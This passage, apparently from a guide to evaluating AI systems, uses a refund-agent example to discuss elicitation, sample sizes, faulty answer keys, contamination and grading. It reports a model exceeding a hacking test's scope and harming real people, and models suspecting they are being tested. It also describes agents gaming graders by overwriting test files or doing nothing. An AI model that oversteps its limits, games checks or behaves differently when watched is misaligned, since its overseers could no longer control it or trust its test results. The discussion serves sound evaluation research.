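Even tasks that faithfully copy the work can produce a score for the wrong system, such as the right model with different tools. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with two sets of tools on the 240 freelance projects in their benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of the projects well enough for a client to accept when it worked through a command line, and 0.8 percent when it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The difference is only about two projects, so chance could easily explain it.

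The failures are better evidence that the setup matters. Across the agents, 17.6 percent of the deliverables had corrupted files, and some failed only because a file was empty or in an unusable format. A client would be right to reject such work, but someone deciding whether to buy the underlying model would want to know whether the model or the software around it caused the problem.

Effort is easy to overlook because it may be a single setting. Many models can spend more or less computation on a request before they answer. Suppose the refund company's engineers test the agent at its highest setting, which costs 60 cents a request, while the finance department has budgeted for a setting that costs almost nothing. The score then describes an agent that customers will never meet, and it is probably too high. If the company decides to pay for the higher setting, the average gain becomes

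$$4(1-e) - 76e - 0.60 = 3.40 - 80e$$

This reaches zero at an error rate of 4.25 percent instead of 5. The better agent therefore has to meet a stricter requirement, and the company should decide which one it is buying before it tests either.

### Has the system had enough help?

Evaluators who have to rule out a danger use *capability elicitation*, which means helping a system perform as well as it can. They may rewrite its instructions, add tools, allow many attempts, switch off safeguards or train it further on the kind of task being tested. If they do too little of this, they may wrongly conclude that the system can't do something it could have done with more help.

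Success in such a test is strong evidence that a model can do the task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Bean and colleagues cite work by Phuong and colleagues, who repeated their trials and found that the highest scores came from outputs the models could produce but usually didn't. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts. An evaluator who makes ten independent attempts has an 82 percent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 200 has a 98 percent chance of at least one.

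Another month of helping the model might always reveal more, so the evaluator has to use the threat scenario to decide when to stop. If the worry is a lone amateur, a few days of skilled effort may be enough, while a state's hacking unit could spend far more than most evaluators can. The evaluator should record the effort along with the result, because a decision maker learns much more from knowing that the model failed after two specialists spent three weeks on it than from knowing only that it failed.

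Most customers asking for refunds won't try to cheat the agent, but a few will try twenty wordings to see which one produces a payment. To test for this, the company could have someone spend a week trying to talk the agent into paying money the company doesn't owe. It should report the largest payment the tester gets separately, since averaging it in with honest requests would hide it.

### Internet access and the conflict between these aims

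Satisfying all three conditions at once is often impossible. Gekker and colleagues, who proposed starting from a threat, use internet access as an example. A real attacker can go online, so an evaluator who cuts off the model's access may underestimate what the model could do in an attack. But a model with internet access may find a published solution to the challenge, and copying it is poor evidence that the model could break into a system nobody has written about.

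Giving agents internet access also creates risks outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had given agents this access in its hacking tests to mirror the tools an attacker would have (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, its model Claude Mythos 5 used that access to take actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

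AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. It had good reason to, but a model tested under tighter controls may have fewer of the tools an attacker would use, so its scores may understate the danger by an unknown amount.

Internet access made the AISI test more like an attack, and removing the safeguards helped the model show its ability. Both choices suit a test of what the model could do if someone misused it, but deciding whether a version with safeguards is safe to sell requires a test with the safeguards on. When resources allow, it is best to run the task in more than one condition and report each result. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts with internet access and 10 percent without, the evaluator knows how much success depends on access and can read the transcripts to see whether the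 model was copying.

The refund company faces a milder version of the same conflict. A test that uses the real payment system can send real money to the wrong people. A simulated system is safe, but it may accept an expired card that a bank would reject. The company could test on the real system with a few of its own cards.

### Does the system behave the same way when it suspects a test?

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. One test involved a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model in the hacking incident. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

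The model may not have changed its behavior in all of those 96 percent of cases. It may consider the possibility that it is being tested and reject it, or believe it and carry on as before. The score still accurately records what the model did, but the evaluator can no longer assume that good behavior in the test will carry over to situations where the model suspects nothing.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. A model misbehaves in 1 percent of test runs and suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, it also misbehaves in 1 percent of the runs where it suspects nothing. If suspicion makes it behave perfectly, all the misbehavior falls in the other 4 percent of runs, and its rate there is 0.01/0.04, or 25 percent. The overall score is 1 percent in both cases. It is also unclear which runs live use resembles, because a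 model that suspects tests this often may suspect them with real customers too.

The evaluator needs to know how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic hasn't provided this. The post quotes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal states during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they connected a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. By cheema's reading, the report gives little or no estimate of how much those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, or in which direction. These figures aren't comparable with AISI's 96 percent, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought.

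Without an estimate, people can explain the same improvement in opposite ways. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the hacking incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. A buyer should trust the newer models more if the cause was better training, but has learned little about how they behave in use if it was awareness of being evaluated.

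Bad behavior is easier to interpret than good behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was simulated. That seems right, because in the original incident the people were real. Good behavior deserves less weight, even if the model doesn't suspect a test. AISI has noted that a sophisticated model might sabotage its users' work only when confident of success, so a test that offers no promising opportunity could miss the tendency.

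The problem is smaller for the refund agent, but it remains. A model doesn't misread a date on purpose, but it might check an order twice if the customer's name is "Test User 14." The company can remove such clues by building test items from real messages. It can also compare the test results with those from the two weeks when the agent drafts settlements for real customers. If the agent errs on 2.5 percent of test requests and 8 percent of similar live ones, the test is misleading in some way, even if the comparison doesn't show which assumption failed. The agent's instructions during those weeks shouldn't mention that an employee will check the drafts, because that would be another clue that the agent is being tested.

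### A test made of paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* shows how closely a benchmark can resemble real work. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. After cleaning these and adding some from other sources, they had 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, data analysis and video games. Each consists of a written brief, any files needed, and a professional's finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

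The agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, scored 2.5 percent, or about six projects. Those agents are more than a year old and newer models are more capable, so suppose a newer agent completes 40 percent of the projects.

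An increase that large would change some decisions. Suppose a buyer pays freelancers $633 a project, the average in the index, and would spend $50 a project to run an agent and check its work. Trying the agent first saves the $633 whenever its work is acceptable. If the work is acceptable on 2.5 percent of projects, the average saving is $16 a project, which doesn't cover the $50. At 40 percent, the average saving is $253. This assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which wasn't true of Manus, whose completed projects made up only 1.2 percent of the total value.

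The calculation also assumes that $50 is enough for the buyer to check whether the work is acceptable. The evaluators could compare it with a professional's finished version, but the buyer is using an agent to avoid paying for one. A buyer who can't tell good work from bad would have to accept everything, and at a 40 percent success rate, 60 percent of it would be inadequate. The overall rate also doesn't help a studio that only wants logos. The projects cover 23 categories, with about ten projects in each on average, which is too few for a reliable success rate on any one kind of work.

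A government couldn't treat the 40 percent score as the share of remote work that AI could take over. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team or conversation with a client, which may raise the score because agents might find that work harder. They also left out content writing, which lowers the score because AI could already do many of those projects. Nobody knows how large either effect is. In the projects they kept, agents were told not to ask questions, though a freelancer with an unclear brief would normally write to the client.

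The refund company would learn almost nothing about its decision from the index. Its agent has to question customers about broken kettles, and a benchmark without conversations can't measure how well the agent does that.

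## Choosing items: how many, from where, and how hard

The refund company has to write its own items, and they should represent all the requests it will get in the coming year, the group named on its planning page. Statisticians call such a group the *population*. Next year's requests don't exist yet, so the company needs a list of past requests that resembles them. Closed tickets leave out customers who gave up. A log of every message customers sent in the past twelve months includes them and also covers last Christmas, but it still misses anyone who looked for the refund page, couldn't find it and never wrote.

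The company should then draw from the log at random. An engineer who looks through it for good examples will probably pick the clear requests, because the right answer to those takes a minute to write down. It can take half an hour to work out who is telling the truth about a scratched table.

Items in which a simulated customer answers questions take longer to prepare than single messages. Suppose the company has time to prepare only 200 of them instead of its original 400, and the agent gets 192 right, a score of 96 percent.

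### These items, or all the requests like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two things that the 96 percent can describe. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of questions like them. The best estimate of both may be 96 percent, but the uncertainty is different. If the company cared only about these 200 items, the only uncertainty would come from the agent's inconsistency from run to run, and running every item a hundred times would remove nearly all of it. A claim about live requests also depends on which 200 requests the company happened to draw, and rerunning them doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

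Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could then conclude that one model did better on those questions, but not that it would do better on others like them. Confidence intervals based on the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions) are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

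The report recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models*, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Such a model estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each item, and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. In the tests, it gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the model makes more assumptions about the data, only some of which an evaluator can check. The refund company has one agent and one trial per item, which is too little data to estimate each item's difficulty, so simple averaging suits it better.

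### How many items are enough

For a score *p* on *n* items, the *standard error* is roughly how far the score would typically fall from the true accuracy if the company drew a fresh set of items each time:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{200}} \approx 0.014$$

That is 1.4 percentage points. People often add and subtract two standard errors to get a 95 percent interval, but this works badly near 100 percent. An agent that got all 200 items right would have a standard error of zero, as if nobody could doubt that it was perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this:

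$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *z* = 1.96, it runs from 92.3 to 98.0 percent. The required level of 95 percent is inside it. At the bottom of the interval the company would lose about $2.16 on every request by letting the agent work alone, and at the top it would gain $2.40. (The original result of 390 out of 400 had an interval of 95.5 to 98.6 percent, entirely above the required level, but those items were all single, complete messages.)

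It is better to decide which agents the test must tell apart and work out the number of items from that. Suppose the company will accept a 5 percent chance of approving an agent that is only 95 percent correct, and wants an 80 percent chance of approving one that is 97 percent correct. In statistical terms this is a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.84, and the number of items is approximately

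$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05} + 0.84\sqrt{0.97 \times 0.03}}{0.97 - 0.95}\right)^2 \approx 630$$

With 200 items, the company would have to require 196 correct answers to keep the first chance below 5 percent. An agent that is 97 percent correct would then pass only 28 percent of the time.

The number of items needed rises steeply as the agents' error rates get closer. Telling 96 percent accuracy from 95 takes about 2,700 items, but by the same standard, about 60 would separate the two agents the head of customer service imagined earlier, with error rates of 2 and 10 percent. So whether 200 items are enough depends on which agents the company thinks it might have.

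### Related items and repeated trials

These calculations treat every item as a separate draw from the log. Suppose an engineer instead draws 40 requests and writes five versions of each, changing the name, the product and the price. An agent that misunderstands the rule on late returns will probably fail all five versions of a late return. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of items by

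$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between results on versions of the same request. If *ρ* is 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 200 items then contain about as much information as 67 separate ones, and the standard error is 2.4 points instead of 1.4.

Repeating trials has a similar limit. The variation in results has one part that comes from differences between items and another that comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same item. With *n* items and *k* trials of each,

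$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nk}$$

More trials per item reduce only the second term. If the two parts are equal for the refund agent, five trials on each of the 200 items give a standard error of 1.07 points, about the same as one trial on each of 333 items. Using those 1,000 trials on 1,000 separate items would reduce the standard error to 0.62 points.

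How much scores vary between questions, and how much between repeats of the same question, depends on the task. The statistical mixed models in the NIST report can estimate both. For example, a set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results differed more between questions. An evaluator with money for more trials should therefore favor new questions for the table problems, while repeats are worth relatively more for the logical arguments.

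### Getting the mix right

Suppose whoever prepared the 200 refund items ran out of time for the difficult ones, so only 40 of the 200 (20 percent) are disputed requests, in which the customer and the company's records disagree. In the log, 35 percent of requests are disputed.

| Kind of request | Items | Correct | Accuracy | Share of live requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 160 | 159 | 99.4% | 65% |
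| Disputed | 40 | 33 | 82.5% | 35% |

Weighting each accuracy by its share of live requests gives

$$0.65 \times \frac{159}{160} + 0.35 \times \frac{33}{40} \approx 0.935$$

The expected accuracy is 93.5 percent, below the required level. By its own cost formula, the company would lose about $1.20 per request with this agent, whereas it would gain 80 cents with one that is 96 percent accurate. The earlier interval did not show this loss because it applies to a population in which 20 percent of requests are disputed. The agent breaks even when about 26 percent are disputed, so someone should count the disputes in the log before anyone pays for more items.

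The corrected figure is also less certain. Its standard error is 2.1 points, nearly all of it from the 40 disputed items. If the company had written the same number of items but made 55 simple and 145 disputed, the standard error would have been 1.3 points. A test doesn't need the same mix as live work if the company knows the live mix and reweights the results to match. It's usually sensible to write more items of the kind on which the agent is unpredictable.

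The same reasoning applies when the items have no obvious categories and differ only in how hard they are. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, point out that an average score implicitly weights each level of difficulty by the number of items there. Two models can look nearly tied on a test full of easy questions and be far apart on the harder ones that a user cares about. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread. In ten of them, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to match it. An uneven spread isn't necessarily a fault, because few users' work is spread evenly over difficulty. Sun and colleagues offer the even spread as a neutral default for people who don't know what mix they need, but the refund company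 can use its log to estimate its mix.

### Items that can tell systems apart

*Item response theory*, a branch of educational testing, describes difficulty with a formula for the chance that a system gets an item right:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the system's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The *information* an item gives about ability is *P*(1 − *P*), which is highest, at 0.25, when *θ* equals *b* and the system has an even chance of answering correctly. At a 99 percent chance it is about 0.01, so it takes about 25 such items to match one at 50 percent. If every item is far too easy or too hard for systems near the required level, they all get almost the same score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, warns that a benchmark can have high reliability across all models and still be unreliable for the strongest ones, once its items are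 too easy for them.

Suppose two agents succeed on 95 and 97 percent of items of one difficulty. On items hard enough that the weaker agent succeeds half the time, the formula gives the stronger one a 63 percent chance of success. About 90 of these harder items would be enough to tell the agents apart, compared with 630 of the easier ones. If the formula holds, a company choosing between suppliers can therefore use far fewer items. But a test made only of hard items can't show how often either agent will err on live requests, so the refund company still needs some simple items and the weights from its log for its own decision.

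Guessing which items are hard is risky. On GPQA-Diamond, Keller and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and the difficulty estimated from the models' answers. The company should instead run a few different agents on a trial set and see which items they get wrong.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly items can become too easy. It is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3 percent for the top model and zero for most of the other leading models. In September 2026, OpenAI's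 *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6 percent for the model of that name.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private and count toward the score. The revision can't explain a rise of more than 90 points. With 41 problems, a score of 97.6 percent means 40 correct, so the next model can beat Astra by one problem at most, however much better it is. Epoch AI has declared the test saturated. One problem is worth 2.4 points, which is the difference between the 90.2 percent that 量子位 gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the 87.8 percent in OpenAI's table.

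In between, the test worked well for a while. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a top score of 38 percent, which left plenty of room for higher and lower scores. Even then, the small number of problems limited what the test could show. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, for a total of eight different problems.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, has the opposite problem. It tested five AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3 percent, and the other four systems solved none. Solving even two open problems is remarkable, so the result is informative about Astra, but it doesn't show which of the other four is best.

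A test can also have both kinds of item and nothing in between. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. The contest therefore revealed little about how far the systems had advanced. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that if a system improves only within a range of difficulty where a test has no items, the test can miss the improvement completely, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats it. The refund company would have this problem if its test had easy cases about cracked kettles and hard ones about suspected fraud, but no ordinary disagreements about whether a scratch was there on delivery.

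### Items with the wrong answer

So far we have assumed that every item has a correct answer key. If eight of the 200 refund items had wrong keys, a perfect agent would score 96 percent and fail the 97 percent cut-off. When the required error rate is 5 percent, wrong keys on a few percent of items matter as much as the agent's own mistakes.

The obvious remedy is to examine the eight items the agent failed, but checking only failures can only raise the score. The company might find three faulty keys among them and report 195 out of 200. Meanwhile, an item on which the agent and the key made the same mistake would still count as a pass. Someone should also check a random sample of the passes. (A grader can also misjudge a trial when the item itself is sound, which is a separate problem.)

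Items written by experts can still contain such errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports an original estimate that 7 percent of FrontierMath problems were faulty. The 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Some of these errors may have been too small to affect a score, but the first estimate was clearly too low. OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位, and Epoch AI then used two AI models to flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to check one by one.

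SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, went through more checking before release and still failed. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in open-source software, and a model has to write a fix without seeing the tests its code must pass. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and discarded the unsuitable ones. For over a year, AI developers routinely reported scores on it when they released models.

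In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped doing so. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

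- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

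OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, and faulty problems are common among those, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole test. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems, which is 16.4 percent of the 500, and there may be more among the unaudited ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated 5 to 10 percent, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed." A model without inside knowledge that solved everything except the 82 faulty problems would score 83.6 percent. The best score was already 80.9 percent, so the benchmark had very little left to measure.

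OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose description called for a single space while the hidden test required two. Top scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, models scoring 80 percent must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which tests people use, but an outside audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, also found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

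An easier way to find suspicious items is to compare results across systems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes an item's *discrimination* as its ability to separate different levels of capability. If strong agents fail an item that weak ones pass, someone should read it. The strong agents may have found an exception in the refund policy that the author of the answer key forgot.

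### Items the system has already seen

A system can pass a broken item if it has seen the answer. *Contamination* means that test items or their solutions were in the model's training data. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's reviewers thought almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

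OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce details of some original fixes or descriptions. Gemini produced the exact change to a line of code when given only the problem's identification number. These results show that the models had been exposed to some of the problems, but not how many points that exposure added to their scores.

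To estimate that, an evaluator can compare old items with ones the developer hasn't seen. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has many of its solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. On the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55 percent of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The easier tiers had only 53 held-back problems, so even a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

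Newly written items remove the worry about exposure, but they may differ in difficulty from the old ones. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent. On a new version with weaknesses from the previous three months, it scored 39 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. Memory of the old weaknesses may explain part of the drop, but the new ones may also be harder to exploit. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need new items as difficult as the old ones.

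Keeping items secret is the other main defense. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a testing program NIST announced in July 2026 uses data that model developers can't see. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find wrong answers, and both SWE-bench audits depended on reading the items. One compromise is to show the items to a few independent reviewers who don't build the systems under test.

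The refund company's messages are private, so its supplier's model has probably never seen them, but the agent may still be able to find the answers during the test. If an item comes from a real request last March, the order record may show the $48 that an employee paid, and the agent can look up the order and copy the figure. Epoch AI handles a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified by deleting the software's later history, which contains the human fix. The company should likewise restore each order record to its state when the customer wrote. It should also keep some items away from the engineers who adjust the agent's instructions. It will need many such items, because a reserve of 50 would reveal only a very large difference in scores.

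## Choosing a grader and correcting for its mistakes

Even with a perfect answer key, a grader has to compare each trial with the key, and it can make mistakes. The refund company's 96 percent means that a grader accepted 192 of 200 settlements, but the number that were right may be different.

### Programs, models and people

A program can compare the payment in the company's records with the $48 in the answer key. A language model can read the whole conversation and judge it against a rubric. An employee who handles refunds can do both, and may notice a problem that the key and rubric don't cover.

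| Grader | Checks well | Tends to miss | Cost | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Exact facts, such as the amount paid and the account it went to | Correct work in an unexpected form, and anything its author didn't think of | Time to write it, then almost nothing per trial | Someone can state the right result exactly |
| Model | Explanations, tone, and answers that can be right in several ways | Persuasive mistakes; its verdict may also change between runs | A few cents per trial, plus a human-graded sample to check it | There are too many free-form trials for people to read |
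| Person | Unexpected faults and unexpected good solutions | Details, when tired or hurried; a colleague may also judge differently | $4 per settlement at the refund company | Trials are few, mistakes are expensive, or another grader needs checking |

Anthropic describes grading programs as brittle when valid work doesn't match the expected pattern, and advises calibrating model graders against people. Calibration matters because model graders vary widely in accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which their accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80 percent. Some judgments are still hard for newer models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical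 arguments.

An evaluation can combine all three. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from the company Cognition, runs tests on the code and uses a model to judge the code's style against criteria that the software's maintainers wrote. The maintainers mark some criteria as "blockers." According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, code that fails any blocker scores zero, and the remaining criteria count toward a weighted total. The refund company could make the correct payment a blocker and give partial credit for a clear explanation.

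Whatever the combination, the company assumes that the grader checks everything the decision depends on, that two experts would agree on the verdict, and that the grader errs equally often for every system the company compares.

### When a grader checks only part of the work

Some of the best evidence on the first assumption comes from software, where programs do most of the grading and people can review the same work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real jobs from two open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests in 38 percent of attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the projects could have used unchanged. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do the job properly. The reviewers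 estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes to fix passing code, on jobs that had taken the developers 1.3 hours on average.

Four submissions are too few to estimate a general rate, and METR's staff didn't maintain the projects. METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), improved on both. It used SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark that OpenAI had abandoned a month earlier. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them.

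To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24.2 percentage points lower, on average, than the scores from the automated tests, and they imply that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Maintainers objected to some patches because of their style, and to others because they broke something else or didn't fix the bug. The tests made far fewer mistakes when they failed a patch. Maintainers who reviewed failed patches found a valid one for only one of 27 problems.

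The study's newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since then. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers usually revise their work after a review. How much the gap matters depends on the decision. Most complaints about style matter to a company that plans to accept patches without review, but not to someone who wants a script for one afternoon.

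Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, suggest listing what the next person needs from the work and comparing that list with what the grader checks. In one task from the programming benchmark APEX-SWE, an agent has to upload a list of users. Six tests check that its script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list. Hua and colleagues examined 25 tasks and found that work containing wrong data could pass every test in 13 of them. In the user-list task, adding one check caught all three faulty scripts they had written.

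Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular benchmarks for agents. In seven, a pass from the grader did not reliably mean that the agent had succeeded. Seven also had faults in the tasks, so that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it. These were the largest errors they measured:

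| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent passed impossible requests by doing nothing | Scores up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the files that tested their work | A score of 100% was possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | The tests varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
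| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites had changed since the graders were new | One agent's score 28 points too low |

On 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response leaves the booking database unchanged, and the grader checks for that. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38 percent, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 percent.

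The refund test would have this fault if its grader checked only payments. When a customer has no right to a refund, an agent that crashes on opening the message would pass because it made no payment. The company should also require a reply that declines the request and gives the correct reason.

### When a grader rejects good work

In one set of 96 tax questions, a model answered $259,487.13 to one question, which was correct to within a dollar. The grading program deleted the decimal point, read the answer as nearly $26 million and marked it wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, changed the program to keep the decimal point and regraded the same answers. The share of answers marked correct rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

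Their audit covered nine public benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to individual cases, much as the refund agent does. Some of the answer keys contradicted the rules. One tax form has the taxpayer subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. For one taxpayer, the program that generated the key left the result at −$1,090, so the key lists a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owes $703. Applying the rule correctly changed 27 of the 300 answers in that benchmark.

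Xiao and Cai also found graders that were too lenient. In one task, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The grader gave full credit to replies with the right total even when they gave the wrong answer about the budget. In another benchmark, a program counted a taxpayer's father twice and left out the taxpayer, which produced the correct total by accident. So if the refund company writes a program to apply its policy, it should check the program's output before using it as the answer key. Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks they could inspect and often examined selected cases, so their results don't show how common such faults are.

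It is sometimes less obvious whether a grader has made a mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test allowed. Anthropic treats the failure as a limit of the test, but an airline might prefer the grader's verdict. The refund agent might similarly discover that a customer who has missed the deadline can exchange a kettle and then return the new one for cash. As with late claims, the head of customer service would have to decide whether that is a correct settlement.

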